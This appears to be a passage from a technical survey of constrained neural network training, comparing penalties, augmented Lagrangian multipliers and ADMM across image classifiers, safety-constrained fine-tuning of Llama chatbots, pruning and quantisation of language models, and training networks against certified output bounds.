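One argument for penalties is that they are practical, because they need only a single loss and the usual training software. Multipliers use the same software, though, and add little time. In the reported measurements, they increased the time for a run from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds on the classification task and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes on the sparsity task.

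Another objection is that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. Ramirez and colleagues answer that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. This is true, but a developer who checks each trained network against the stated limit and rejects those that fail has the same assurance with either method. The remaining advantages of multipliers are that they need fewer training runs and, on problems like the cosine example, find solutions that no penalty would.

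Training with multipliers is also difficult, because non-convexity causes convergence problems and damping adds settings that may need retuning for each new problem. A network that satisfies a constraint on its training data may also violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weaknesses. That is a fair defence of multipliers against penalties, but it doesn't help a user who needs the constraint to hold on new data. For smaller problems they suggest sequential quadratic programming, which usually needs far fewer steps. Each step requires computing the gradient of every constraint and solving a simplified version of the constrained problem, which takes too much computation for large networks.

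### How much violation was left in image classifiers

In 2023, Lavado and colleagues tested the augmented Lagrangian schedule on four image classifiers: a small convolutional network (CNN), two larger standard networks (ResNet13 and VGG11), and GENEOnet, which is designed to have interpretable parameters. The constraints required all four to have nearly orthogonal weight matrices and a small total weight size, and GENEOnet to have non-negative parameters as well. The data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs). The table compares a fixed penalty (FP) with the augmented Lagrangian (AL). "Violation left" is the violation at the end of training as a share of the violation at the start.

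| Network and data | Violation left, FP | Violation left, AL | Accuracy, FP | Accuracy, AL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 72% | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| GENEOnet, MNIST | 72% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| ResNet13, CIFAR-100 | 11% | 14% | 72% | 77% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 47% | 46% | 72% | 73% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 19% | 12% | 36% | 44% |
| GENEOnet, CIFAR-10 | 72% | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| ResNet13, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 12% | 71% | 88% |
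| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 32% | 62% | 87% |

The augmented Lagrangian was more accurate in all eight cases, but it left between 12% and 74% of the initial violation, and in five cases it left more than the fixed penalty did. However, its absolute violation at test time was smaller in five of the eight cases. The abstract's claim that the method also satisfies the constraints better is therefore only partly right.

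Each figure is an average over 50 to 100 runs with different settings, so the fixed-penalty averages include runs with badly chosen weights. This probably explains part of the large differences in accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also means the comparison measures robustness to the choice of settings more than the best performance of each method. GENEOnet's 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

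If the constraints entered training as the paper's formulas suggest, no method could have brought the total violation to zero, because two of them conflict. One sets the total size of the weights to zero, which requires every weight to be zero, while the orthogonality constraint requires every column of a weight matrix to have length one. A useful network can, however, satisfy the non-negativity constraint exactly. Lavado and colleagues say that every method enforced it throughout training, although the fixed penalty had to be weighted heavily, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

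### Behaviour at the data points

Multipliers can enforce constraints on a network's behaviour as well as on its weights. But unless c is a certified bound, training can evaluate a behavioural constraint only at the inputs in its data.

In *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian*, Lakshmi Priya P. K. and Schwung (2026) train networks to imitate an unknown machine, then use them to build a controller that cancels the machine's nonlinear behaviour. For this to work, certain products of the networks' derivatives must be zero throughout the operating range, but the training problem imposes these equations only at the recorded states. For a machine described by three numbers, 1,000 recorded states would give 2,000 equations. Lakshmi Priya P. K. and Schwung assume that the recordings cover the operating range well enough.

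### Language models with a limit on average harm

The gap between the data and the requirement is wider for language models, since users can type anything. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

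Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits the score in two. A reward model R rates how helpful a response is and a cost model C rates how harmful it is. According to Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, the training problem is to maximise the average of R(x, y) subject to

average of C(x, y) ≤ b,

where x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's response to it, and b is the limit. A single multiplier is enough for this. For any given λ, the chatbot trains on the combined score R − λC, and λ rises while the average cost is above b.

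Hounie and colleagues use a cost model in which a negative cost marks a response as harmless, so very harmless responses to easy prompts can offset harmful responses to difficult ones. The cost is also only a prediction, so the constraint does not prevent a dangerous answer that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless.

Most later methods, from 2024 to 2026, still constrained the average. Some replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training on pairs of responses, which Hounie and colleagues say often works as well or better. In 2025 Botong Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to several costs, and in 2026 Tiankai Yang and colleagues adapted it to separate categories of unsafe content. With separate limits, harmless answers about fraud can no longer offset harmful ones about violence, but each limit still applies to the average within its category.

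High-confidence variants address a different weakness: the average cost over a sample may be lower than the true average. The developer sets some prompts aside, computes an upper confidence limit for the average cost on them, and accepts the chatbot only if this limit is below b. Suppose the average cost on 2,500 independent prompts is −0.10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% upper limit is then about −0.05, so the chatbot passes if b is zero. This statistical guarantee covers only the average cost, as the cost model scores it, on prompts like those in the sample.

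### A constraint on each training sample

Hounie and colleagues replace the average with one constraint per training sample. In their safety experiment they fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The objective is to stay close to a helpful but unsafe version of the model on ordinary instructions. Two sets of constraints apply:

- For every unsafe prompt, the probability of a stock refusal must be above a threshold.
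- For every ordinary prompt, the probability of a refusal must be below a threshold.

The second set is there because safety training tends to make models refuse harmless requests.

Each sample i has its own multiplier λᵢ. If ℓᵢ is the quantity that must stay at or below ε, the sample adds

α·max(0, ℓᵢ − ε + λᵢ/(2α))² − λᵢ²/(4α)

to the loss, with α fixed in advance. This is the augmented Lagrangian for an inequality. Because of the term λᵢ/(2α), the penalty starts before the sample violates its limit, and the more trouble a sample has caused, the earlier it starts. The algorithm updates only the multipliers of the samples in the current batch, so the extra work is a few operations per sample. On one task, Hounie and colleagues measured about 910 seconds for a pass through the data, against 939 with an average constraint.

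Some samples may be mislabelled or have limits that are impossible to satisfy, and their multipliers would keep growing. A relaxed version lets each sample exceed its limit by an amount uᵢ and adds a penalty of β·uᵢ² to the loss. The larger β is, the more strictly the limits hold. This makes training more robust, but it turns the hard constraint back into a soft one, whose weight β someone has to choose.

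The clearest evidence against average constraints comes from a search task. A network scores ten passages for each query, and the correct passage must outscore each of the nine wrong ones by a set margin. With the tightest average constraint, the network exceeded this margin by about 155 points on average over the test queries, but fell short of it by about 145 in the worst 5% of cases. With a constraint on each sample, the shortfall in the worst 5% was only about 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the run. In Hounie and colleagues' results, raising the weight of a fixed penalty from 0.1 to 10 also cut the violation in the worst 5%, from 224 to 21, although they write that larger fixed penalties leave the largest violations in place.

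Constraining only the average can also let a model reduce one kind of error while making more of another. In a second task, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to decide when to use a software tool, when to ask the user for missing information, and when to say that it couldn't help. The F1 score for each category combines the share of that category's cases the model finds with the share of its answers in that category that are right. With average constraints, the model's F1 score was 87% for recognising that it couldn't help but 60% for asking for information. With a constraint on each sample, the scores were 79% and 77%.

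Hounie and colleagues also tested the plain Lagrangian on the search task. When they reduced its step size from 1 to 0.001, ranking quality (1 means that the correct passage always comes first) dropped from 0.71 to 0.49. With the augmented version, quality stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, and it barely changed when α rose from 1 to 1,000.

For the safety task, the table gives three results for each model. The refusal rate is the share of held-out unsafe prompts that the model refused. The harmless rate is the share of its responses to a second set of prompts for which a cost model gave a rating of harmless. The win rate measures helpfulness. It is the share of comparisons, corrected for length, in which a GPT-5.1 judge chose the trained model's response over the original model's.

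| Training | Refusal rate | Rated harmless | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, loose | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average constraint, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, tight | 100% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Constraint on each sample | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Relaxed, β = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

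A tight average constraint is about as safe here as a constraint on each sample, but constraints on each sample give a win rate about four points higher at the same level of safety. They also reduce the size of violations in the worst 5% of test cases from 0.31 to 0.09.

The refusal rate makes all of these models look safer than they are. Hounie and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it begins with one of a few phrases, such as "I'm sorry", even if it then helps anyway. The cost model scores the whole response, and it classified 3.4% of the best model's responses as harmful. The unsafe training prompts came from three categories (violence, financial crime and privacy violations), and the refusal test used held-out prompts from the same three. None of the prompts came from someone searching for wording that gets past the refusals.

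Hounie and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the relaxed problem on the training samples has no duality gap, so a suitable α avoids the difficulty in the cosine example. This guarantee applies to the best possible weights and multipliers, which an actual training run may not find. It also covers only the training samples, and the relaxation may loosen the limits on those. Hounie and colleagues leave bounds for new prompts to later work.

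The method failed to generalise to new prompts. In a first attempt with a different safety data set, the individual constraints changed the model's behaviour on the training prompts but left the distribution of violations on test prompts almost unchanged. Hounie and colleagues then built the data set used for the table, keeping only examples rated by more than two annotators, all of whom agreed. In another experiment, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, their method ranked 5% more of the training pairs correctly than a standard method did, but the same number of test pairs.

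## Alternating between a learning step and a projection step

Multiplier methods need the gradient of the constraint, and some constraints have no useful gradient. For example, the number of nonzero weights in a network stays the same when a weight moves from 0.3 to 0.2, so its gradient there is zero. A projection can still enforce a limit on that number in a single step. ADMM keeps two copies of the weights, one updated by gradient descent and the other by projection, and uses multipliers to bring them into agreement.

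### The three steps

Let w stand for all the weights of the network and S for the set of weights that satisfy the constraint. ADMM introduces a copy z of the weights and solves

minimise F(w) subject to w = z, with z in S.

The copy has to satisfy the constraint, while w is free to follow the loss. Apart from a term that contains neither w nor z, the augmented Lagrangian for the equation w = z equals

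F(w) + (ρ/2)·‖w − z + u‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and u, the scaled multiplier, is the list of multipliers divided by ρ. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, use this form to prune language models. Each round has three steps:

1. w ← the minimiser of F(w) + (ρ/2)·‖w − z + u‖²
2. z ← the point of S nearest to w + u
3. u ← u + w − z

Step 1 is ordinary training with an extra term that pulls w towards z − u. This step has no exact solution in a large network, so the program takes several gradient steps instead. Step 2 is a pure projection because z does not appear in F. Step 3 adds the remaining disagreement between w and z to u. If a weight is 0.2 in w and zero in z, that entry of u grows by 0.2 and pulls w harder towards zero in the next round.

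For common structural constraints, the projection is exact and fast because the squared distance is a sum over separate weights. Setting a weight of 0.3 to zero adds 0.09 to the sum, regardless of the other weights. Zeroing the weights smallest in magnitude until k remain therefore gives the nearest point with k nonzero weights. If each weight may take only certain values, rounding each one to its closest allowed value gives the nearest allowed point.

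So z satisfies the constraint after every round, even if the algorithm never converges. The weights w usually violate it until the two copies agree. A developer who needs the constraint to hold therefore returns z. This doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the training step minimised the loss at w, and the loss at z may be much higher.

### Two weights worked by hand

Suppose the loss is ½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₂ − 2)² and at most one weight can be nonzero. The best point is (3, 2) without this limit and (3, 0) with it. The loss at (3, 0) is 2, compared with 4.5 at (0, 2), the best point when only w₂ is nonzero.

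Here step 1 has an exact solution. Setting the slope to zero gives

w = (a + ρ(z − u))/(1 + ρ), where a = (3, 2).

With ρ = 1 and both z and u starting at zero, the first three rounds are:

| Round | w | w + u | z | New u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (2.25, 0.5) | (2.25, 1.5) | (2.25, 0) | (0, 1.5) |
| 3 | (2.625, 0.25) | (2.625, 1.75) | (2.625, 0) | (0, 1.75) |

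The distance from w to (3, 0) halves in every round, and the multiplier u tends to (0, 2), where it exactly cancels the gradient of the loss with respect to the second weight.

The outcome depends on ρ. If the algorithm settles, it must settle at a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. Step 3 then requires w = z, and step 1 requires ρu to equal minus the slope of the loss. At (3, 0) the slope is (0, −2), so u = (0, 2/ρ) and

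w + u = (3, 2/ρ).

The projection returns (3, 0) only if the first entry of w + u is at least as large as the second, which means ρ ≥ 2/3. At (0, 2) the slope is (−3, 0), so w + u = (3/ρ, 2), and the projection returns (0, 2) only if ρ ≥ 1.5. There are no other fixed points, because the slope with respect to the weight that the projection keeps must be zero.

When ρ is below 2/3, there is no fixed point, so the algorithm never converges. With ρ = 0.5 and a start at zero, it soon approaches a pattern in which z cycles through (4.08, 0), (3.36, 0) and (0, 3.30), with losses of 2.58, 2.06 and 5.35. Stopping at an arbitrary round always gives a feasible answer, but one time in three its loss is more than twice the best possible.

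When ρ is 1.5 or more, the worse answer, (0, 2), is also a fixed point. With ρ = 2, the algorithm still finds (3, 0) from zero, but if it starts at z = (0, 2) with u = 0, it stays at (0, 2). With ρ = 1 and the same start, it leaves (0, 2) in the second round and goes on to reach (3, 0). If ρ is small, the algorithm may therefore switch endlessly between sets of nonzero weights, and if ρ is large, it may never leave a set it chose early.

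Nobody knows the corresponding thresholds for a large network. Lee and colleagues chose values of ρ between 0.0001 and 0.2 for six language models, and for sparsities of 70% and above they start ρ at zero and raise it gradually. For large enough ρ, their convergence theorem guarantees only a fixed point of the kind derived here, so it does not rule out answers like (0, 2).

### Pruning language models

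In 2017 Cong Leng and colleagues used ADMM to train image classifiers whose weights could take only a few values. In 2018 Tianyun Zhang and colleagues used it for pruning, which means setting most of a network's weights to zero. Researchers have since applied both ideas to language models with billions of weights.

Most pruning methods for language models work on one layer at a time, choosing sparse weights to reproduce the original layer's outputs on a small sample of text. ALPS (2024), for example, solves each layer's problem with ADMM. Lee and colleagues argue that this is the wrong objective, since small errors in each layer add up and the best sparse network need not reproduce the original layers. Their method, ELSA, runs ADMM on the whole network with the usual next-word prediction loss.

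The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave ten possible words equal probability would score 10. Accuracy is an average over seven tests with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions.

| Weights set to zero | Perplexity, ALPS | Perplexity, ELSA | Accuracy, ALPS | Accuracy, ELSA |
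|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 7.3 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 50% | 9.0 | 9.8 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| 60% | 11.3 | 11.3 | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| 70% | 20.4 | 14.1 | 45.0% | 46.2% |
| 80% | 47.2 | 19.6 | 36.8% | 40.4% |
| 90% | 180.9 | 23.1 | 32.0% | 38.5% |

ELSA predicts text far better at 70% sparsity and above, but at 50% and 60% it is slightly less accurate than ALPS. The accuracy figures don't support Lee and colleagues' claim that ELSA retains "high model fidelity" at up to 90% sparsity. Four of the seven tests offer about four answers per question and three offer two, so guessing would score about 36% on average. At 90% sparsity ELSA scores less than three points above that. On one of the two-answer tests it scores 52.71% at 70%, 80% and 90% sparsity, and many of the other pruned models have exactly the same score, so these models probably give the same answer to every question. All of the pruned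 models meet the sparsity constraint exactly, but most of the ability that these tests measure has gone.

ELSA also changes how the projection measures distance. The nearest sparse point in ordinary distance can have a high loss, because some small weights matter a great deal. ELSA therefore minimises a weighted sum of squared changes, multiplying each weight's squared change by an estimate of how sharply the loss curves in that weight's direction. The training algorithm already stores these estimates. Suppose two weights are 0.5 and 0.4, with estimates of 1 and 4. Zeroing the first adds 0.25 to the sum and zeroing the second adds 0.64, so the projection removes the larger weight. Each term in the sum still depends on only one weight, so the projection remains exact. On a 3-billion-weight model, this change reduced perplexity from 65.4 to 48.7 at 90% sparsity, but only from 29.4 to 28.2 at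 70%.

With 90% of its weights at zero, LLaMA-2-7B needed 2.9 gigabytes of memory instead of 13.6 and generated text 2.5 times as fast on a consumer graphics card. Producing the sparse model took 1.78 hours on four data-centre GPUs. ADMM's memory use is a greater obstacle than its running time, because z and u are each as large as the model and must be stored alongside the training algorithm's own records. A variant of ELSA stores these in low precision, which cuts their memory by 55% and makes pruning feasible for a 27-billion-weight model.

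*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ETAPS, a newer method that does better without ADMM. ETAPS removes weights in 32 stages and trains a small correction to some of the surviving weights between stages. When the target is to remove 90% of the weights, the first stage removes about 8%. Stage 16 brings the total to 79% in less than a quarter of the training steps, which leaves most of the training for the last and hardest part. Each stage removes the weights with the smallest product of size and average gradient. A removed weight never returns, whereas in ADMM it can, because w keeps a nonzero copy of it.

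Randrianantenaina and colleagues report that ETAPS achieves lower perplexity than ELSA across six models at every sparsity they tested from 50% to 90%. For LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, perplexity is 17.4 with ETAPS and 23.2 with ELSA, but accuracy is 38.8% and 38.4%, so neither model is much above guessing. ETAPS ran on one GPU instead of four and used about half the GPU time.

Their results also cast doubt on how much ADMM improves on the simpler recipe of pruning once with a quick rule called Wanda and then retraining the remaining weights. At 90% sparsity, Lee and colleagues measured a perplexity of 34.9 for this recipe, much worse than ELSA's. Randrianantenaina and colleagues measured 24.3, which is close to ELSA's 23.2. In their tests, ELSA is clearly better only at higher sparsity. At 99%, its perplexity is 40.0, compared with 68.6 for the simpler recipe.

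All three methods guarantee the same number of zeros because each removes weights by a rule that fixes how many remain. Any improvement from ADMM is in accuracy.

### Rounding weights to a few values

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A weight normally uses 16 bits, and with only 3 it can have just eight values. Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value is the exact projection, but other allowed weights can change the network's outputs less. Suppose a unit computes 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂, its two inputs are always equal, and the allowed weights are whole numbers. Rounding makes both weights 0, so the unit always outputs 0. The weights 1 and 0 are further from the original weights, but they give an output of x₁, which is much closer to the original 0.8x₁.

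Lucas, Makni and colleagues (2026), in *ADMM-Q*, let ADMM search for such combinations one layer at a time. The aim is to reproduce the original layer's outputs on sample text. Since a layer's outputs are linear in its weights before the fixed function applies, the squared error is a quadratic function of the weights, and step 1 has an exact solution:

W = (H + ρI)⁻¹(HŴ + ρ(Z − U)).

Ŵ is the original weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and H records how strongly the layer's inputs vary and how they vary together. If H = I, this is the formula from the two-weight example. Step 2 rounds W + U to the allowed values.

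In language models, a few inputs are far larger than the rest and dominate H, so the method first has to rescale the weights. On Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, perplexity at 3 bits rose from 10.1 to 14.7 without the rescaling. The method can also refit the grid of allowed values during the run. At the end, it tries moving pairs of weights one grid value up or down and keeps the moves that reduce the error, with the result staying on the grid throughout.

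The table compares ADMM-Q with GPTQ on Qwen3-8B. GPTQ is a standard method that rounds one group of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Perplexity is measured on a different text collection from the one in the pruning table, and accuracy is an average over nine tests.

| Bits per weight | Perplexity, GPTQ | Perplexity, ADMM-Q | Accuracy, GPTQ | Accuracy, ADMM-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
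| 16 (original) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 68.9% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 54.4% | 57.8% |
| 2 | 32.9 | 17.7 | 41.4% | 47.1% |

At 4 bits, ADMM-Q is more accurate than GPTQ on three of the five Qwen3 models tested and less accurate on the other two. At 2 and 3 bits, it is more accurate on all five. Quantising the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, took less than two hours on one GPU.

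Lucas and colleagues prove that W and Z converge to the same quantised matrix, because ρ grows in every round and the gap between the copies is at most a constant divided by ρ. The theorem does not establish how good that matrix is. In the two-weight example, a large ρ made both candidates fixed points, so agreement between the copies does not show that the algorithm has found the better one.

Changing the format is easy with ADMM because only the projection depends on the format. Lucas and colleagues kept the unevenly spaced values of another method, SqueezeLLM, but replaced its nearest-value rounding with ADMM updates, which lowered perplexity on Qwen3-8B at 2 bits from 15.1 to 9.7. *3BASiL* (2026) uses ADMM to replace each layer's weight matrix with the sum of a sparse matrix, which has to meet a hard limit, and a low-rank matrix, which takes little space because it is the product of two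 narrow matrices.

*Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) applies a similar decomposition while a model is first being trained. Its learning step has no exact solution, so gradient steps approximate it. It penalizes the sum of the low-rank part's singular values instead of setting a hard limit on the rank, which is the number of singular values that aren't zero. This makes the structure soft in the sense of the first section. A gap also remains between the trained weights and the sum of the two parts, so a developer who deploys the sum has to measure its accuracy again.

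### Splitting the network into its layers

ADMM can also split a network along its layers. In 2016 Gavin Taylor and colleagues used this to train networks without gradient descent. The method treats the values inside the network as variables of their own and turns the network's equations into constraints. For a network with one hidden layer, the problem is to minimise the loss at the output v₂ subject to

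v₁ = W₁x + b₁, a₁ = ReLU(v₁), v₂ = W₂a₁ + b₂.

The program now optimizes the weights together with v₁, a₁ and v₂, which take separate values for each training example. Each subproblem is simple when the other variables are fixed. For instance, finding W₁ given v₁ is an ordinary least-squares fit. Different processors can work on different layers, and no gradient has to pass through the whole network, where it may shrink to almost nothing.

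These advantages require a lot of memory and computation. For a layer with 1,000 units and 60,000 training examples, a₁ alone has 60 million entries. The exact least-squares step also requires inverting a matrix, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the layer's width. *ADMM for Efficient Deep Learning with Global Convergence* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments by Taylor and colleagues in which a network of just 300 neurons needed more than 7,000 processor cores.

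Their own version, dlADMM, replaces each of these subproblems with a simpler quadratic approximation, which avoids the inversion, so computation time grows with the square of the width. It also updates the layers from last to first and then from first to last, so that information about errors at the output reaches the early layers sooner. Only the equation for the last layer has a multiplier. The equations for the hidden layers become quadratic penalties with a fixed weight ν, so the solution can violate them if that lowers the loss enough.

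Wang, Li and Zhao (2021), in *A Convergent ADMM Framework for Efficient Neural Network Training*, explain that applying ADMM to the exact equations is computationally intractable because they are nonlinear. Later variants loosen the hidden equations as well:

- Xu, Li and Xing (2023), in *ADMM Algorithms for Residual Network Training*, treat networks whose layers add their result to their input. They penalise the nonlinear equations, and their convergence proof covers smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent but not ReLU.
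- Ebrahimi, Batista and Deghat (2024), in *AA-DLADMM*, allow each activation to differ from the value the network would compute by up to a tolerance ε, and penalise violations of the linear equations. They state that the exact problem returns as ε grows without limit, but ε has to shrink to zero for that.

### What a leftover residual means

In pruning, a residual is a difference between two copies of the weights, and returning z removes it. In layer-wise splitting, a residual means that the values in the training program differ from those the network would compute. The finished network always satisfies its own equations because it computes every activation from them, so a residual left after training appears as outputs that differ from those in the training program.

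Consider a single hidden unit with input x = 1, first weight 1 and second weight 10, so that the network outputs 10. The target is 9. While the program holds the weights and v₁ fixed, it chooses the activation a by minimising

½(10a − 9)² + (ν/2)(a − 1)².

The solution is a = (90 + ν)/(100 + ν). With ν = 1 this is about 0.901, so the output in the training program is 9.01 and the loss is almost zero. But the network itself outputs 10, and its loss is 0.5. The next weight multiplies the residual of 0.1 inside the network by 10, which produces an error of about 1 at the output.

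Later updates of the weights can narrow this gap, but some of it generally remains because all the training examples share the same weights and each may need a different activation. Raising ν reduces the gap but slows progress, as with any quadratic penalty. The reliable check is to discard the extra variables after training, run the network normally and measure its loss again.

The residual matters more if the output has to obey a limit. Layer-wise splitting makes the output a variable, so the program can keep that variable at or below 9.5 with a simple projection that replaces any larger value with 9.5. The network's actual output can still exceed the limit. In the example, the output variable is 9.01 but the actual output is 10. Even with no residual, the limit would hold only at the training examples, since the program has no output variables for other inputs.

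### The projection that behavioural constraints lack

Imposing a structural constraint can destroy a behavioural guarantee that held before. Take a network with three identical hidden units whose output is

ReLU(x) − 0.6·ReLU(x) − 0.6·ReLU(x) = −0.2·ReLU(x).

The original network's output never exceeds zero. If a pruning method keeps only the largest of the three output weights, the network becomes ReLU(x), which is 1 at x = 1. Pruning or quantising a network therefore invalidates any proof about its behaviour, and a verifier has to start again with the new weights.

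One might instead apply ADMM directly to the behavioural constraint. Let S be the set of weights for which the network's output is at most 0 on the whole input region. The three steps remain the same, and if step 2 could be carried out, every z would give a network that provably satisfies the constraint. The only difficulty is finding the nearest point of S.

For the smallest networks, the projection can be computed by hand. The network v·ReLU(w·x), with x from −1 to 1, complies if v ≤ 0 or if w = 0. From w = 1 and v = 3, setting w to zero moves the weights by 1 and setting v to zero moves them by 3, so the nearest compliant network has w = 0 and v = 3. It outputs zero for every input, so the learning step would have to recover everything the original network could do.

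A second hidden unit already breaks the weight-by-weight calculation. For v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x) with both w₁ and w₂ positive, the requirement is

v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ ≤ 0.

The change one weight needs now depends on the other three. If w₁ or w₂ is negative, a different inequality applies, so the projection has to compare several cases. With offsets, more inputs and more layers, the number of cases grows very quickly.

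Projecting weights exactly onto S is at least as hard as verifying that a network meets its specification over a region, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks. A program that could project any weights exactly onto S could also verify any network, because it would return the weights unchanged exactly when the network already complied. So no efficient algorithm can compute the projection for all ReLU networks unless P = NP.

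A certified bound U(θ) makes compliance easier to check, but projection is still not simple because the bound depends on products of weights from different layers. ADMM can help train a network against such a bound, but only if the program splits the bound's equations into manageable parts.

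## Training against a bound that covers every input in a region

ADMM can enforce a behavioural constraint if the training problem also contains the variables of a proof, even though projecting weights onto the set that satisfies the constraint is too hard. Soletskyi and Dalrymple showed this in 2024 on the two concentric spheres. Their program searches jointly for weights that classify the points well and a proof that the output is at most 0 everywhere in the inner ball.

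### Turning the inner maximum into variables

The requirement is U(θ) ≤ 0, where U is the semidefinite bound on the output over the ball. U is found by maximising over matrices P that stand in for the pairwise products of the network's values. Solving this problem from scratch after every change to the weights would be slow. Stopping early would be unsafe, because it gives a value below U, which may also be below the network's true maximum.

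The maximisation has a dual, which is a minimisation over multipliers y, one for each constraint of the relaxation. Every set of multipliers that meets the dual's conditions gives an upper bound on U, and outside degenerate cases the lowest of these bounds equals U. Any such set with a bound of at most 0 therefore proves that the network is safe, even if other multipliers would give a lower bound.

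Take f(x) = w·ReLU(x) − 1 for x from −1 to 1, with w positive. The true maximum is w − 1. For every positive number α,

f(x) ≤ α + w²/(4α) − 1.

To see why, let z = ReLU(x), which lies between 0 and 1, and let α > 0 be the multiplier for the constraint x² ≤ 1, with the other multipliers already chosen well. The right side minus the left is α(1 − z²) + α(z − w/(2α))². Neither term can be negative, so the bound always holds, though poor multipliers make it looser. If w = 0.8, then α = 0.4 gives a bound of −0.2, the exact maximum. Setting α = 0.2 gives 0, which still proves safety, but α = 0.1 gives 0.7, which is too loose to prove it.

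Training can now adjust w and α together, and the problem no longer contains a maximum. For a full network it becomes

minimise F(θ) subject to aᵀy + c ≤ 0 and 𝒜ᵀ(y) − C = S.

The bound is aᵀy + c. The weights appear in 𝒜, a, C and c, which encode the constraints and objective of the relaxation. S must be positive semidefinite, which generalises the fact that the squared term in the example can't be negative. The multipliers are valid only if the matrix equation holds.

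### The seven steps of the loop

The augmented Lagrangian needs a multiplier for each of the two constraints. For the limit on the bound it is a single number λ. For the matrix equation it is a matrix, which serves as a running estimate of P. A slack variable s, which may not be negative, turns the limit into the equation aᵀy + c + s = 0. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Find the best y with everything else fixed, by solving a system of linear equations.
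2. Find the best S by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix and setting the negative ones to zero.
3. Update P in proportion to the error that remains in the matrix equation.
4. If that error is larger than a tolerance δ, return to step 1 without touching the weights.
5. Find the best s, replacing it with zero if it would be negative.
6. Update λ in proportion to aᵀy + c + s, so that it rises while the bound is too high.
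7. Take one gradient step on the weights, rebuild 𝒜, a, C and c from the new weights, and return to step 1.

Steps 1 to 4 improve the proof for fixed weights, and steps 5 to 7 use that proof to correct the weights. Step 2 is a true projection onto the positive semidefinite matrices, which form a convex set. The nearest such matrix is easy to compute, unlike the nearest safe network.

### Results on balls and boxes

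The table shows five of the eight network sizes that Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained, each with two hidden layers. They ran everything on one Apple M2 Pro chip. The last two columns give the time to verify the trained network, either by solving the semidefinite relaxation again or with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting into cases.

| Inputs | Units per hidden layer | Accuracy | Training | Semidefinite check | α,β-CROWN |
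|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 91.8% | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 8 | 24 | 93.4% | 22 s | 3 s | 106 s |
| 10 | 30 | 96.9% | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 60 | 93.0% | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
| 40 | 120 | 91.8% | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

All of these networks provably meet the specification, so they classify every inner point correctly and make errors only on the outer sphere. With 40 inputs, 8.2% of all points are misclassified, or about 16% of the outer ones.

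All eight accuracy figures in the paper match multiples of 1/256 after rounding, which suggests that each comes from 256 test points. If so, the sampling error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the differences between most rows mean little.

The comparison of verification times is biased towards the semidefinite method, because these networks were trained to lower their semidefinite bound and not their linear bounds. But α,β-CROWN's time rose from 508 seconds at 9 inputs to 7,484 seconds at 10, and a constant-factor speed-up would not offset that growth.

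Training time also grows, though more slowly. The work per round grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so a network with ten times as many inputs and hidden units as the largest one here would need about 1,000 times as long for each round. With the same number of rounds, training would take two weeks instead of 1,209 seconds.

The results are much worse when the region is a box. Soletskyi and Dalrymple replaced the two spheres with the surfaces of two boxes and required an output of at most 0 throughout the inner one. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 2 inputs to 88.1% with 3, 82.5% with 4 and 61.7% with 5. Labelling every point "inner" would give 50%, so the 5-input network classifies fewer than a quarter of the outer points correctly. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the semidefinite bound is too imprecise on boxes to guide training. That is plausible, but they report no box results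 for a network trained without the constraint, so some of the drop could be due to the networks' small size or the difficulty of the optimisation.

### What the proof rests on

The number aᵀy + c is a valid bound only if the matrix equation holds exactly, but during training it holds only approximately. In the example, suppose that w = 1 and α = 0.5, so the bound is 0. A gradient step then raises w to 1.05. The stored multipliers still give a bound of 0, although the network now outputs 0.05 at x = 1. With the new weight, the correct bound for α = 0.5 is about 0.051, but the program obtains this bound only after repairing the matrix equation.

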